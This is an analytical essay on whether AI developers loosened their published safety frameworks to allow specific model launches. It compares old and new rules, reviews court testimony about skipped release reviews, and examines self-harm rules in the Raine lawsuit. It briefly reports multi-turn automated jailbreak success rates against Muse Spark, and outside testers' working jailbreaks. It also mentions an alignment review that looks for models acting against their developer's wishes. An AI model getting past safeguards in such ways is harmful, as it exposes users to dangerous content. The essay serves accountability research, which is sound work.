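The most important change concerns persuasion. GPT-4o's medium rating for persuasion in 2024 was already the highest that the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed for a release. Version 2 has no threshold for persuasion. OpenAI said it would address persuasion through other policies, including the Model Spec.

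Under the old text, OpenAI would have needed a persuasion rating of medium or below for both models to launch them on 16 April. If it had run the old tests, the launch needed the change only if at least one model scored high. If OpenAI had stopped running the tests because it knew the new rule was coming, the old rule would have delayed the launch at least until it had run them.

In the other areas, both versions have a level called high, but they define it differently. A model rated below High under version 2 could in principle have counted as high under the first version, so an investigator also has to compare the test results with the old definitions.

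OpenAI also weakened its promise to give outside researchers and governments access to its models. The old promise set no minimum number of testers or days, so OpenAI could have kept it by giving fairly modest access. Obsolete cites a Financial Times report from that April, which said OpenAI had cut its safety testing time from months to days. If the report is right, it's a reason to worry about the quality of the tests, but short testing alone wouldn't have broken this promise.

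The new footnote on smaller, adapted or compressed versions of models could have mattered for o4-mini. OpenAI would have needed the footnote only if it had skipped safety measures because o4-mini came from a model below High. If OpenAI assessed o4-mini in its own right, the footnote made no difference.

The competitor clause was new in version 2, and OpenAI announced it in the changelog. It looks like the most suspicious addition because it mentions rivals and appeared the day before a launch. But OpenAI can use it only for models that reach High or Critical, and only with a public acknowledgement. OpenAI reportedly placed o3 and o4-mini below High in all three areas that version 2 covers, and it isn't known to have made that acknowledgement. If the system card confirms those ratings, OpenAI had no High safeguards to lower and the clause played no part in this launch. OpenAI can still use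 the clause for stronger models.

Whether o3 and o4-mini needed the change to launch thus depends mostly on persuasion, and this can't be settled until someone finds a persuasion rating for them on the old scale. An accusation based only on the two dates and the competitor clause relies on the wrong clause.

### Meta's "do not release" rule and Muse Spark

Muse Spark, which Meta launched on 8 April 2026, was its first model after nine months spent rebuilding its AI technology from the ground up (Fortune, 2026). The second version of Meta's safety framework dates from 7 April, and Meta announced it the next day in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta said publicly that it had tested the model extensively under the updated framework before deployment. Extensive testing takes more than a day, so Meta's staff must have been using the new rules, or a draft of them,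 before Meta published them.

Under version 1.1, Meta's measure for a high-risk model was "Do not release". *Silent Revision* also quotes a rule that Meta wouldn't release a model externally if its evaluations indicated high risk. In version 2, the measure is "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may release a high-risk model if it has defined, implemented and validated enough safeguards to bring the risk down to moderate or lower, and has strong additional evidence that the safeguards can withstand attacks.

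Meta disclosed this change in its changelog and described the whole framework as more rigorous. That description has some basis, because the requirement for evidence about attacks is stricter than anything in the old sentence. *Silent Revision* classifies the change as both stricter and looser.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, almost three weeks after the launch, gives the rating needed for the old-rule test. Meta rated the model without safeguards as high risk for chemical and biological weapons, because it couldn't rule out that public access would materially contribute to the threats it had identified. It rated cybersecurity and loss of control as moderate or lower. It judged that refusal training, detection of persistent misuse and long-term monitoring reduced the chemical and biological risk to moderate or lower.

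Read literally, the old rule would have blocked Muse Spark, because Meta's evaluations indicated high risk and version 1.1 prohibited releasing such a model. On this reading, the change was necessary for the launch, and a few more weeks wouldn't have helped, because the model's underlying abilities would have been the same.

But version 1.1 also required Meta to implement mitigations to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. That requirement makes most sense if Meta could then release the model. On this second reading, "Do not release" meant "do not release yet", so Muse Spark could have launched on 8 April under the old rule, and the change only made explicit what Meta was already allowed to do.

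The rest of the old text doesn't clearly favour either reading. In version 1.1, Meta defined its high and moderate levels by how much a model helps someone carry out a threat scenario. A model helps less when safeguards make it refuse, so the definition could apply to the model with or without them. Under Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework Version 2*, staff typically assign the level from tests on a model without safeguards, then assess the remaining risk before deciding on release.

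I find the literal reading somewhat more convincing, mainly because Meta listed the measure as changed. If Meta had always been free to release high-risk models with safeguards, it would have had less reason to describe the measure that way. Still, the best evidence would be how Meta's reviewers applied the old rule before Muse Spark, if they ever had to.

Meta could also argue that the old rule never applied to Muse Spark, because its unannounced edits to version 1.1 had removed models that only match the most advanced ones from the framework's scope. Meta's report describes Muse Spark as competitive with Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 on most measures, which could put it in that excluded group if those are the right models for comparison. This would be an awkward defence, since it replaces one quiet weakening of the rules with another. It still shows why the test needs the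 last text in force, which here is the edited copy of version 1.1.

Even if the launch needed the change, Meta has a reasonable case for it. A flat ban suits a company that publishes its models' weights, because users can then remove the safeguards. But Meta released Muse Spark as the model behind its own assistant, Meta AI, where it keeps control of the safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules already allowed them to release models at a comparable level with adequate safeguards. If Meta had kept the ban as models grew more capable, it might never have released another leading model.

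That case depends on the safeguards working, and the evidence is mixed. The deployed system refused 98 and 99.4 per cent of requests in two sets of dangerous biological and chemical requests, the best results among the four models Meta compared. But when an automated attacker adapted over several turns, Muse Spark broke Meta's content rules in 44.6 per cent of cases, compared with 37.6 for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 for Claude Opus 4.6. That test covered disallowed requests in general, so it doesn't measure the failure rate for weapons requests. Outside testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks, and Meta fixed most of them before the launch. A sceptic could fairly ask whether this amounts to the "strong additional evidence" that the new rule requires, but that would be a question about compliance with version 2.

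The change has since mattered for a second model, Muse Spark 1.1. In its July 2026 evaluation report, Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards and judged the remaining risk moderate or lower, and it released the model.

Another edit in the same revision could matter for later models. Under version 1.1, if a model reached the critical level and Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, the company would "stop development" and implement the measures in a table. The same sentence in version 2 mentions only the measures in the table. This weakens the rule only if the table no longer requires a halt. Muse Spark wasn't rated critical for any risk, so its launch can't have needed this edit, and an accuser who looked only at that launch would have no reason to notice it.

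### The day employees got Claude Mythos Preview

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, employees got the first early version of that model the same day. The card is dated 7 April, so outsiders learned six weeks later that the dates matched.

The relevant launch here is internal. Version 2.2 covered internal use, since its deployment standards protected against misuse by Anthropic's employees as well as its customers. For a model notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed, Anthropic had to test whether the new model was sufficiently far below each threshold. Three of these could have mattered for Mythos:

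- For a model that could fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, Anthropic needed ASL-3 security and the "affirmative case" about models with goals of their own.
- For a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress, it needed at least ASL-4 security, which protects the weights against theft by states.
- For a model that could substantially help a state's weapons programme, it expected to need ASL-4 for both security and deployment.

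Version 3.0 dropped the first of these thresholds and no longer requires security against hostile states. If Anthropic couldn't rule out one of the two higher thresholds on 24 February, the old rule could have been a serious obstacle to the launch. If the only problem was the junior-researcher threshold, Anthropic might have met the requirement without much delay, since its reports on sabotage risk address many of the same questions as an affirmative case.

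Before giving employees the model, Anthropic carried out a 24-hour alignment review, which it hadn't done for earlier models. Such a review looks for signs that a model will act against its developer's wishes. It wouldn't establish that the model was far below the weapons threshold, and it's unclear whether the review would have served as an affirmative case.

The old text is also vague about timing. Under it, Anthropic would "ideally" finish testing and reach a decision within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable, but it isn't entirely clear whether employees could use the model in the meantime. If they could, Anthropic might have allowed internal use on 24 February under either version.

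Anthropic later restricted the model to selected partners because it could find and exploit software flaws. That decision doesn't support the accusation, because the old rule, version 2.2, wouldn't have required Anthropic to do more than it did. Version 2.2 had no cyber threshold, and Anthropic had promised only to assess such abilities and consider measures such as tiered access.

The matching dates suggest that someone may have planned for internal use to begin when the new policy took effect, but they could also be a coincidence. Either way, testing whether the launch needed the change requires Anthropic's assessment, as of that day, of Mythos against the old thresholds.

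### Verdicts

| Change and model | Old requirement that could have blocked the model | Verdict | Missing fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, Claude Opus 4 | Protection against theft by nearly all employees | Can't say | Whether Anthropic's security on 22 May 2025 met the standard in version 2.1 |
| OpenAI 2, o3 and o4-mini | A persuasion rating of medium or below | Can't say; the competitor clause probably played no part | Each model's persuasion rating on the old scale |
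| Meta 2, Muse Spark | No release of a high-risk model | Necessary on a literal reading; unnecessary if safeguards could lift the ban | How Meta's reviewers applied version 1.1 to a model with safeguards |
| Anthropic 3.0, internal use of Claude Mythos Preview | Stronger safeguards unless the model was far enough below each threshold | Can't say | What Anthropic had concluded about the old thresholds by 24 February 2026 |

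## The internal records that would settle the question and how they are obtained

The developers of Claude Opus 4, o3, Muse Spark and Claude Mythos Preview probably have documents containing the facts that outsiders lack. OpenAI's staff, for instance, know whether anyone ran the old persuasion tests on o3. Other documents could show why a developer changed a rule, which public evidence almost never does.

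The table ranks nine kinds of record from most to least useful for telling whether a rule was changed for a launch or for other reasons. A message such as "we have to ship before Google" is little help, because people in a competitive industry write such things whether or not anyone is changing the rules.

| Record | If the company changed the rule for the launch | If it changed the rule for other reasons |
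|---|---|---|
| Request that started the revision | Cites a requirement the model has failed or will miss, and a fixed launch date | Cites a scheduled review, a new law or a fault in the rule |
| Dated drafts and comments | The loosened clause first appears after the launch plan or a failed test | The clause is in a draft older than the launch plan |
| Exceptions and waivers | Managers seek a waiver for this model, fail to get it and propose an amendment | Nobody seeks a waiver, or the company had long granted the same one without any deadline |
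| Test plans and results | Staff fail, cut or postpone a test that the new rule no longer requires | The model passes every old test before the rule changes |
| Written dissent and the replies | Managers answer objections by pointing to the launch date | Both sides argue about whether the clause makes sense |
| Board papers | Directors get different reasons from those that staff gave one another | Directors and staff get the same reasons |
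| Minutes and votes of review bodies | Members take up the rule and the model together, at short notice | Members discuss the rule over several meetings, without reference to the model |
| Messages about a rival's launch | Staff mention the clause as an obstacle to answering the rival | Staff mention only features, prices and publicity |
| Launch calendar and its changes | The revision speeds up when managers bring the launch forward | The launch date moves and the revision keeps its own schedule |

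### Reading the records

If a product manager writes on 2 March that the model won't meet section 4 by the 20th, and asks whether the policy team can amend that section, the message is about as strong as evidence of motive gets. The reply matters too, because the person who approves the change may be someone else, who may have agreed because the clause was badly written.

People often make awkward requests in person, so investigators will sometimes find no record of one even when the accusation is true. If, to invent some figures, they would find a record in 40 per cent of cases where a company changed a rule for a launch and in 2 per cent of other cases, the likelihood ratio would be 20. Someone who thought the accusation 25 per cent likely from the dates alone would then raise that estimate to 87 per cent if investigators found a record. A search that found none would lower it only to 17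 per cent.

An old draft can clear a company almost as decisively. If 5 per cent of guilty companies and 60 per cent of innocent ones had the loosened clause in a draft from before the launch plan, finding one would lower the same person's estimate that the company is guilty from 25 per cent to about 3. The investigator needs the original file with its editing history, since a PDF made later won't show who typed the clause or when. Even an authentic early draft can mislead, because staff may know a year ahead that the next model will be much stronger, and loosen a rule with that model in mind before anyone has scheduled its launch.

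A waiver request is useful evidence because it shows that a rule was in the way. If a company refused a waiver in March and amended the rule in April, it evidently thought the launch needed the change. Past waivers can also support the company's case. If it had waived the same requirement for three earlier models when it was in no hurry, the amendment may only have formalized its existing practice.

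Test records mainly show whether the launch needed the change. Investigators should compare the original test plan with the testers' logs and find out who stopped a test, when and why. Testers can have good reasons to stop a test, such as a fault in the scoring, but a reason logged at the time is more convincing than one given a year later. Investigators should also look for results that arrived after the release decision, because the people who approved the release can't have relied on them.

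Managers write board papers for directors who can reject a change, so the papers tend to present the best case for it. They are much more useful when read alongside staff messages. If engineers wrote that the model was about to fail a requirement, and the board paper mentions only "simplification", someone kept the main fact from the directors. US courts similarly treat an employer's shifting explanations as a possible sign of pretext in discrimination cases.

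Minutes rank low because someone writes them afterwards, briefly, and often with a lawyer's help. Zvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes an example from a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. When OpenAI was creating its for-profit arm, the director Holden Karnofsky objected that the plan undervalued the nonprofit. According to notes from the time, he voted against the plan. A lawyer for the board said his dissent might be a reason for further investigation, and the minutes list him as abstaining, apparently without his consent. OpenAI answered that several employees remember him abstaining, and supplied the minutes. But the minutes can't settle a dispute about their own accuracy, so investigators should also ask for the participants' notes.

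A reader of these records can easily count one fact several times. If a manager's request leads to a comment on the draft, and the comment leads to a paragraph in a board paper, the three documents are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### Challenger: the same records, two accounts

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state, interviewed more than 160 people and examined about 122,000 pages of documents. The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the same archive for her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and reached a different view of the people involved.

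The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. After a flight in April 1985, engineers found that gas had burned through the main ring in one joint and damaged the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, imposed a launch constraint, which meant the problem was serious enough to stop a launch. He then waived it for each of the next six flights and for Challenger's last. NASA's procedure allowed a waiver if there was sufficient reason to think the problem wouldn't occur on that flight. The senior officials who gave the final approval didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

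On the evening of 27 January, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned NASA in a teleconference that the rings might not seal in the cold. Thiokol recommended against launching below 53°F, the joint temperature on the coldest flight so far, and the forecast was much colder. Mulloy objected that the eve of a launch was the wrong time to invent new launch criteria. Thiokol's staff then left the call for about half an hour to confer. During that break, a senior executive told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers decided without polling the engineers, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

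The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position at NASA's urging and against its engineers' views, "in order to accommodate a major customer". It also thought the waivers had come at the expense of flight safety. Written dissent helped show what Thiokol had known. In a July 1985 memo, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly had warned that the joint could cause a catastrophe with loss of life.

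Vaughan had also expected to find misconduct, and at first she took the waivers for rule-breaking, but she then learned that they were a routine part of NASA's procedure. Each time the rings came back damaged, engineers and managers analysed the damage, decided that the joint could tolerate it, and used that decision as the starting point for the next case. She called this the normalisation of deviance. The schedule shaped what people regarded as normal, which could happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule or trading safety for a launch date.

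In Vaughan's account, the engineers' argument on the last evening was also weak by the standards they normally had to meet. Gas had leaked past the rings on one of the warmest flights as well as on the coldest. Nobody had compared all the flights for the teleconference. When the commission later plotted every flight, including those without damage, the pattern was much clearer. The rings had been damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above.

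Both accounts are consistent with the flight having needed the waiver, but they disagree about why people granted it. The waiver can't resolve that, because it looks the same whether or not the signer believed the reasons on it. Vaughan's case relies on years of earlier paperwork in which the same people had accepted similar reasoning. Someone investigating an AI developer should therefore ask for the files on earlier waivers and amendments, including those made when no launch was near. If reviewers accepted equally thin reasons then, they probably didn't bend the rule for this launch in particular. That would weaken the accusation but offer little reassurance, since a company that loosens its rules by habit may be more dangerous than one that did it once.

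### Who can get the records

In a US civil case, each side can demand documents that are relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case, and can question witnesses under oath in pretrial depositions. But a plaintiff first needs a claim that a judge will allow to proceed, and a company's decision to rewrite its own policy usually isn't grounds for one. So the records come out in lawsuits about other matters, such as the Raine family's lawsuit over ChatGPT and a teenager's suicide. Judges often let companies mark documents as confidential, so the public may see only the exhibits and what the parties quote in their filings. Journalists can ask the court to unseal more.

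A request for records should be narrow, because a demand for "all documents about safety" tends to lead to months of argument. It might cover the editing history of one section, the logs of the tests that section required, and the messages of six named people between the first draft and the release. At least one of the six should come from the product side. Outside evaluators and business partners are also worth asking, because they keep their own copies of test plans and emails, which the developer can't delete.

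State attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission can demand documents and sworn answers before they sue, so they can investigate a suspicious change without having a strong case. They generally keep what they find confidential unless they take action. The European Commission can request documents from providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

Directors are often better placed to get the records than any of these. Delaware law, which governs both OpenAI and Anthropic, lets a director inspect a company's books and records for purposes reasonably related to the director's role. A director can use that right in the week before a launch, when the findings can still affect the decision.

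Outside auditors see only what their contracts or the law allow. The organisations embedded at OpenAI might notice that someone had cut a test short, but they wouldn't necessarily see emails about amending a policy. Anthropic's annual compliance reviewer could check whether an amendment had the required approvals. Neither would learn why a manager wanted the change unless its remit covered the revision file.

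Employees may know where that file is. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026, bars developers from punishing or gagging certain employees who report a danger. It has several conditions:

- The employee's job must include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.
- The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem.
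- The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. If employees show in court that their report contributed to their punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished them anyway for legitimate reasons. Employees who win can recover their legal fees.

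This protection may not cover some versions of the accusation. The product manager who was told to "fix section 4" may not have a safety role, and a developer that properly amends and publishes its policy may not have violated SB 53. The act also doesn't list journalists among the people an employee can safely tell. California's general whistleblower law covers more employees, but mainly when they report suspected violations of the law.

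An employee doesn't have to take copies of documents, and doing so could breach a contract. It's often enough to tell the attorney general a document's title, its approximate date and who has it, because the attorney general can then demand the document.

### What Musk v. OpenAI put on record

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, gives some idea of what discovery and sworn testimony can produce. Musk alleged that chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman had abandoned the company's charitable mission to enrich insiders. The evidence about how OpenAI reviews releases came out as part of that dispute. According to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman — Day 4*, the judge told the lawyers, "This is not a trial on the safety of AI".

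Much of that evidence concerned the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest backer. Microsoft has written that the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021, and that models that reach agreed capability thresholds need a review before their first release or downstream deployment.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India before the board had evaluated it. Journalists had already reported the incident. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from reporter Keach Hagey's book, states that Altman failed to tell OpenAI's directors about the test. In the New Yorker account that Zvi quotes, an employee pulled the director Tasha McCauley aside as she left a meeting and told her about "the breach".

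The New Yorker's findings also contain a partial defence of OpenAI. According to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, OpenAI had advised against the test and Microsoft went ahead without clearance. If so, Microsoft was mainly responsible for skipping the review, but that doesn't explain why a director had to hear about it from an employee.

In a video deposition, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said Altman had once told her, incorrectly, that the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the same board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo raised what appears to be the same episode with David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance. Molo claimed that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. According to Piedmont Exedra, Schizer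 said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

Schizer was assuming that Molo's facts were true, so his answer isn't evidence that OpenAI skipped the review. Murati's account is better evidence because she was describing a conversation she took part in, though it's one person's recollection. The board's log, together with a message from the lawyer who supposedly gave the clearance, would be better evidence than either. A log would also help with an earlier episode from Hagey's book. Altman told the directors in winter 2022 that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but the director Helen Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

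*OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting* (Miller, 2026) reports that several witnesses disputed the claim that OpenAI had abandoned its safety commitments for profit. One of them, OpenAI's chief futurist Joshua Achiam, said that in 2018 he had called Musk's own approach to AI "reckless". Both sides' witnesses had money at stake. The American Bazaar reports that Achiam's stake in OpenAI was worth more than $10 million, and Schizer estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from his work for Musk's side. Altman rejected Musk's central claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had tried to "steal a charity", according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

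The court did not decide whether OpenAI had skipped safety reviews. On 18 May the jury took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, as Fortune (2026) reports. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026), the jurors answered only questions about the time limit, and Musk said he would appeal.

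The evidence is also of limited use for judging the accusation that developers change rules to launch models. In these episodes people allegedly skipped or misdescribed a review, but nobody is accused of rewriting the rule that required it. The episodes also predate OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023. They do show that directors can be badly informed about a release review if they rely on the chief executive's account. McCauley testified, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

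Even a trial of this size may not produce a decisive document. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that two weeks of testimony had produced no "smoking-gun document, text message, or legal contract". The judge said the case depended on which witnesses the jurors believed.

### Lawyers, conversations and deleted messages

Legal privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications in which it seeks or receives legal advice. This could hide much of the record of a policy revision. OpenAI's legal department, for example, runs the process for changing the company's Frontier Governance Framework, so lawyers will have written or commented on many of the drafts.

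The protection covers legal advice but not the underlying facts, so a company can't hide a failed test by emailing the result to a lawyer. It also doesn't normally cover business advice from a lawyer. In federal cases the company has to describe what it is withholding, usually in a log with dates, authors and recipients. If the log lists 14 messages between the head of product and the legal department on the day after a failed test, investigators can see that the two were in contact right after the test, even without reading the messages. A company that defends itself by saying its lawyers approved the change will often have to disclose their advice.

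Spoken decisions are harder to recover. The public knows about the "management hat" remark before the Challenger launch because people in the room testified about it. Investigators can question each participant separately and compare the answers with calendars, private notes and messages sent straight after the meeting, but this doesn't always work. After OpenAI's board fired and rehired Altman in 2023, an outside investigation ended without a published report. Altman told the New Yorker that he believed all the directors who joined after his return had received oral briefings on it. In the passage that Zvi quotes, a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". A written report with a distribution list would have shown which directors were sent the findings.

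Auto-delete tools can erase the informal messages in which people are most candid. In February 2026 OpenAI accused xAI of "systematic and intentional destruction" of evidence, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Accuses Musk’s xAI of Destroying Evidence in Court Fight* (2026). xAI and Musk's social media platform X had sued OpenAI and Apple over the use of ChatGPT in iPhones. OpenAI alleged that xAI had directed employees to use auto-deleting tools for every aspect of its business, even while xAI was planning the lawsuit.

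The Decoder's *OpenAI accuses Musk's xAI of systematic evidence destruction in antitrust case* reports OpenAI's claim that the plaintiffs had produced no emails, texts, Signal messages or XChat messages. OpenAI asked the court to appoint a neutral forensic inspector and to order employees of both companies to stop using such tools.

These are one litigant's claims about another, and a company can withhold documents it still has because it is disputing the request. The case is not about safety rules, but if the allegation is true, messages about xAI's safety policy probably went through the same tools. xAI has published no explanation for any of its four policy revisions, so an investigator might find no record of the reasons for them, public or private.

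### When a missing record is evidence

US federal courts accept a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen, provided that the organisation regularly kept records of that kind and nothing suggests they are unreliable. Suppose a company logged 39 of its last 40 safety reviews, and the log has no entry for the model in question. If the review took place, the chance of a missing entry is about 1 in 40. If it didn't, a missing entry is almost certain, and so about 40 times as likely. If the company had logged only 20 of the 40, a missing entry would be only about twice as likely without a review, which is weak evidence.

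OpenAI has committed to documenting its Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, so the lack of a recorded decision for a model that needed one would be significant evidence. The lack of any message about a rival is much weaker evidence, because no company promises to write down every conversation about its rivals. Even a significant gap in the records usually supports only a narrow conclusion, such as that nobody carried out a review, and doesn't show the reason.

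Deleted messages need more careful interpretation, because companies routinely delete old messages to save money or protect privacy. In federal court, a party must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant messages once it should expect a lawsuit. If it doesn't, and the lost messages can't be recovered or replaced, the judge can order measures to make up for the harm. The judge can tell jurors to assume the messages were unfavourable to the party only after finding that it meant to deprive its opponent of them.

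A journalist or director can apply a similar standard by asking when the company chose its deletion settings and whether they applied to everyone. A 90-day limit that the whole company has used for years is weak evidence of concealment. It's far more suspicious if managers switched one channel to 24-hour deletion on the day they began discussing the clause. Employees who object may also want to avoid leaving records. According to Zvi, before the board fired Altman, the director Ilya Sutskever assembled about 70 pages of evidence against him and sent it as disappearing messages because he feared Altman.

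Missing records can also undermine a company's defence. A company that says it drafted the loosened clause in February, before anyone had planned the launch, should be able to produce the February file. If its software saves every version but the company produces only an undated PDF, the board has little reason to accept the February date.

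## A full example: the self-harm rules and the launch of GPT-4o

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-4o. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. At first the suit was mainly about the model's design and a hasty launch. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, said the case would be about whether OpenAI had "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market", as Arshad reported in *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025).

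On 22 October 2025 the family amended the suit to allege that OpenAI had weakened its self-harm rules five days before it launched GPT-4o, and again the following February. According to *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025), the amendment changed the legal theory from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could raise the damages.

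The new claims are in the *First Amended Complaint* by the family's lawyers, Edelson PC. It quotes OpenAI's documents and press reports alongside the lawyers' own allegations, so it helps to separate the three.

| Point | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| In 2022 OpenAI told reviewers that ChatGPT should refuse requests for certain self-harm content | Document |
| ChatGPT had to refuse every conversation about self-harm | Allegation about what that document meant |
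| Under the Model Spec of 8 May 2024, the model "should not change or quit the conversation" and "must not encourage or enable self-harm" | Document |
| GPT-4o launched on 13 May 2024 | Document |
| Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google's event on 14 May | Allegation |
| OpenAI squeezed safety tests into a week | Press report, repeated in the complaint |
| OpenAI had planned months of tests, and Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | Allegation |
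| On 12 February 2025 OpenAI moved the self-harm ban to another part of the Model Spec | Document |
| OpenAI changed the rules so that people would use ChatGPT more | Allegation |

The family says the May 2024 wording came about because OpenAI wanted longer conversations and because the rush left too little time to write consistent rules. Neither explanation implies that the old rule would have stopped GPT-4o from launching, so the family's claim is somewhat different from the accusation that OpenAI changed a rule to let the model launch.

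### Did the 2022 and 2024 texts cover the same thing?

OpenAI wrote the *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines* for the people who reviewed ChatGPT's answers during its training. The guidelines date from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, as Fortune (2023) reported. If a user requested "inappropriate content", the reviewer was supposed to write a refusal such as "I can't answer that". Inappropriate content included self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it.

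Edelson PC argues that ChatGPT therefore had to refuse any discussion of suicide, but the wording is narrower than that. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal hasn't asked for content that promotes self-harm, and may not have asked for anything. The other categories also suggest that OpenAI was listing kinds of content rather than whole topics. The list included political content intended to influence the political process, but the same guidelines included instructions for reviewers on how ChatGPT should discuss abortion and other disputed subjects.

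The family's reading has some support, though. "Depicts" is a broad word, and OpenAI excluded sex education from the adult category but made no similar exclusion for self-harm. Reviewers with only one line of guidance may also have refused anything close to the subject, to be safe.

The next table compares the 2022 text with OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) and OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), taking the 2022 text literally.

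| Situation | 2022 guidelines | May 2024 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with self-harm | Refuse | Refuse, whatever users or developers say | Refuse, and tell the user that help is available |
| A user says they feel suicidal | Not clearly covered | Listen, encourage them to seek support, give crisis resources where applicable, and don't change or quit the conversation | Much the same in more detail, but "never" change or quit the conversation |
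| A user supplies text about self-harm and asks the model to rework it | Refuse if the result promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm | Comply if this adds no significant new information | Don't encourage or enable self-harm |

On this reading, the 2024 ban on encouraging or enabling self-harm replaced the 2022 category, and the sentence about staying in the conversation addressed a situation the older text hadn't clearly covered. OpenAI dropped "depicts", so a short story that portrays self-harm is no longer clearly off limits, but it added "enable", which covers practical help that doesn't promote self-harm.

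The literal reading fits the 2022 text better, but that doesn't prove OpenAI left its rules for distressed users alone. OpenAI may have had other instructions that it didn't publish, and it could have changed the guidelines at any point in the 17 months between the December update and the Model Spec. Saved conversations from 2023 would be useful public evidence. If they show ChatGPT answering distressed users with sympathy and a crisis number, the alleged policy of flat refusal had ended before May 2024 or had never existed.

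If the rules changed materially, OpenAI did not announce it. Its post introducing the Model Spec listed six rules and ten default behaviours, and none of the headings mentions self-harm or mental health. Readers had to open the full document to find the ban, in the section on hazardous information, and the sentence about not quitting, in the section on being helpful without overstepping. OpenAI also presented the Model Spec as a new document, so it did not list differences from the 2022 guidelines.

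### What happened on 8 May

OpenAI described the text of 8 May as a first draft. It wrote that it had "not yet used the Model Spec in its current form", though parts came from documentation it had already used in training. It also asked the public for comments. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* gives the deadline as 22 May, nine days after GPT-4o's launch, and notes that OpenAI hadn't said whether it would act on the comments.

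The launch version of GPT-4o therefore can't have learned from the document as published. The public had already been trying the model under another name for weeks, so OpenAI had done most or all of its training before 8 May.

If the sentence about not quitting the conversation came from older internal documentation, it may have shaped GPT-4o, but OpenAI adopted it on some earlier, unknown date. If it was new in May, it came too late to shape the version that launched on the 13th. Either way, the five-day gap between publication and launch doesn't show when OpenAI changed the instructions its trainers followed.

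The new wording could still have affected Adam Raine's conversations, which began in September 2024. OpenAI updated GPT-4o several times after its launch and could have used the Model Spec for some of those updates. That possibility matters for the lawsuit, but not for whether OpenAI changed a rule so that it could launch the model in May.

### Is staying in the conversation weaker protection?

The instructions to keep a conversation about self-harm going and not to encourage self-harm don't strictly conflict, though Edelson has called them contradictory. A model can refuse to describe a method, give a crisis number and continue the conversation, as OpenAI recommends in its own examples.

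OpenAI also ranked the instructions. The ban is a rule, which no user or developer can override. Staying in the conversation is only a default, so a company that built a product on GPT-4o could have told the model to end such conversations. OpenAI added a reminder of the ban next to that default. The family's lawyers are therefore wrong that the Model Spec made engagement the "primary directive", or that it told the model to stay "no matter what".

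A better argument for the family is that long conversations give the model more chances to fail. If each reply has a probability $q$ of breaking the ban, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ replies is

$$1 - (1 - q)^n.$$

With $q$ at 0.1 per cent, the chance is about 2 per cent over 20 replies and 63 per cent over 1,000. The formula assumes $q$ stays constant, but OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its safeguards may not activate during longer conversations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *ChatGPT pulled teen into a ‘dark and hopeless place’*. If $q$ rises as a conversation goes on, the chance over a long conversation is higher than the formula gives.

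The tests that Edelson PC cites from OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 support the same conclusion. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly 100 per cent of the time when testers asked a single question, but only 73.5 per cent of the time in conversations with several rounds. The questions in the longer conversations may also have been harder, so length may not explain the whole drop.

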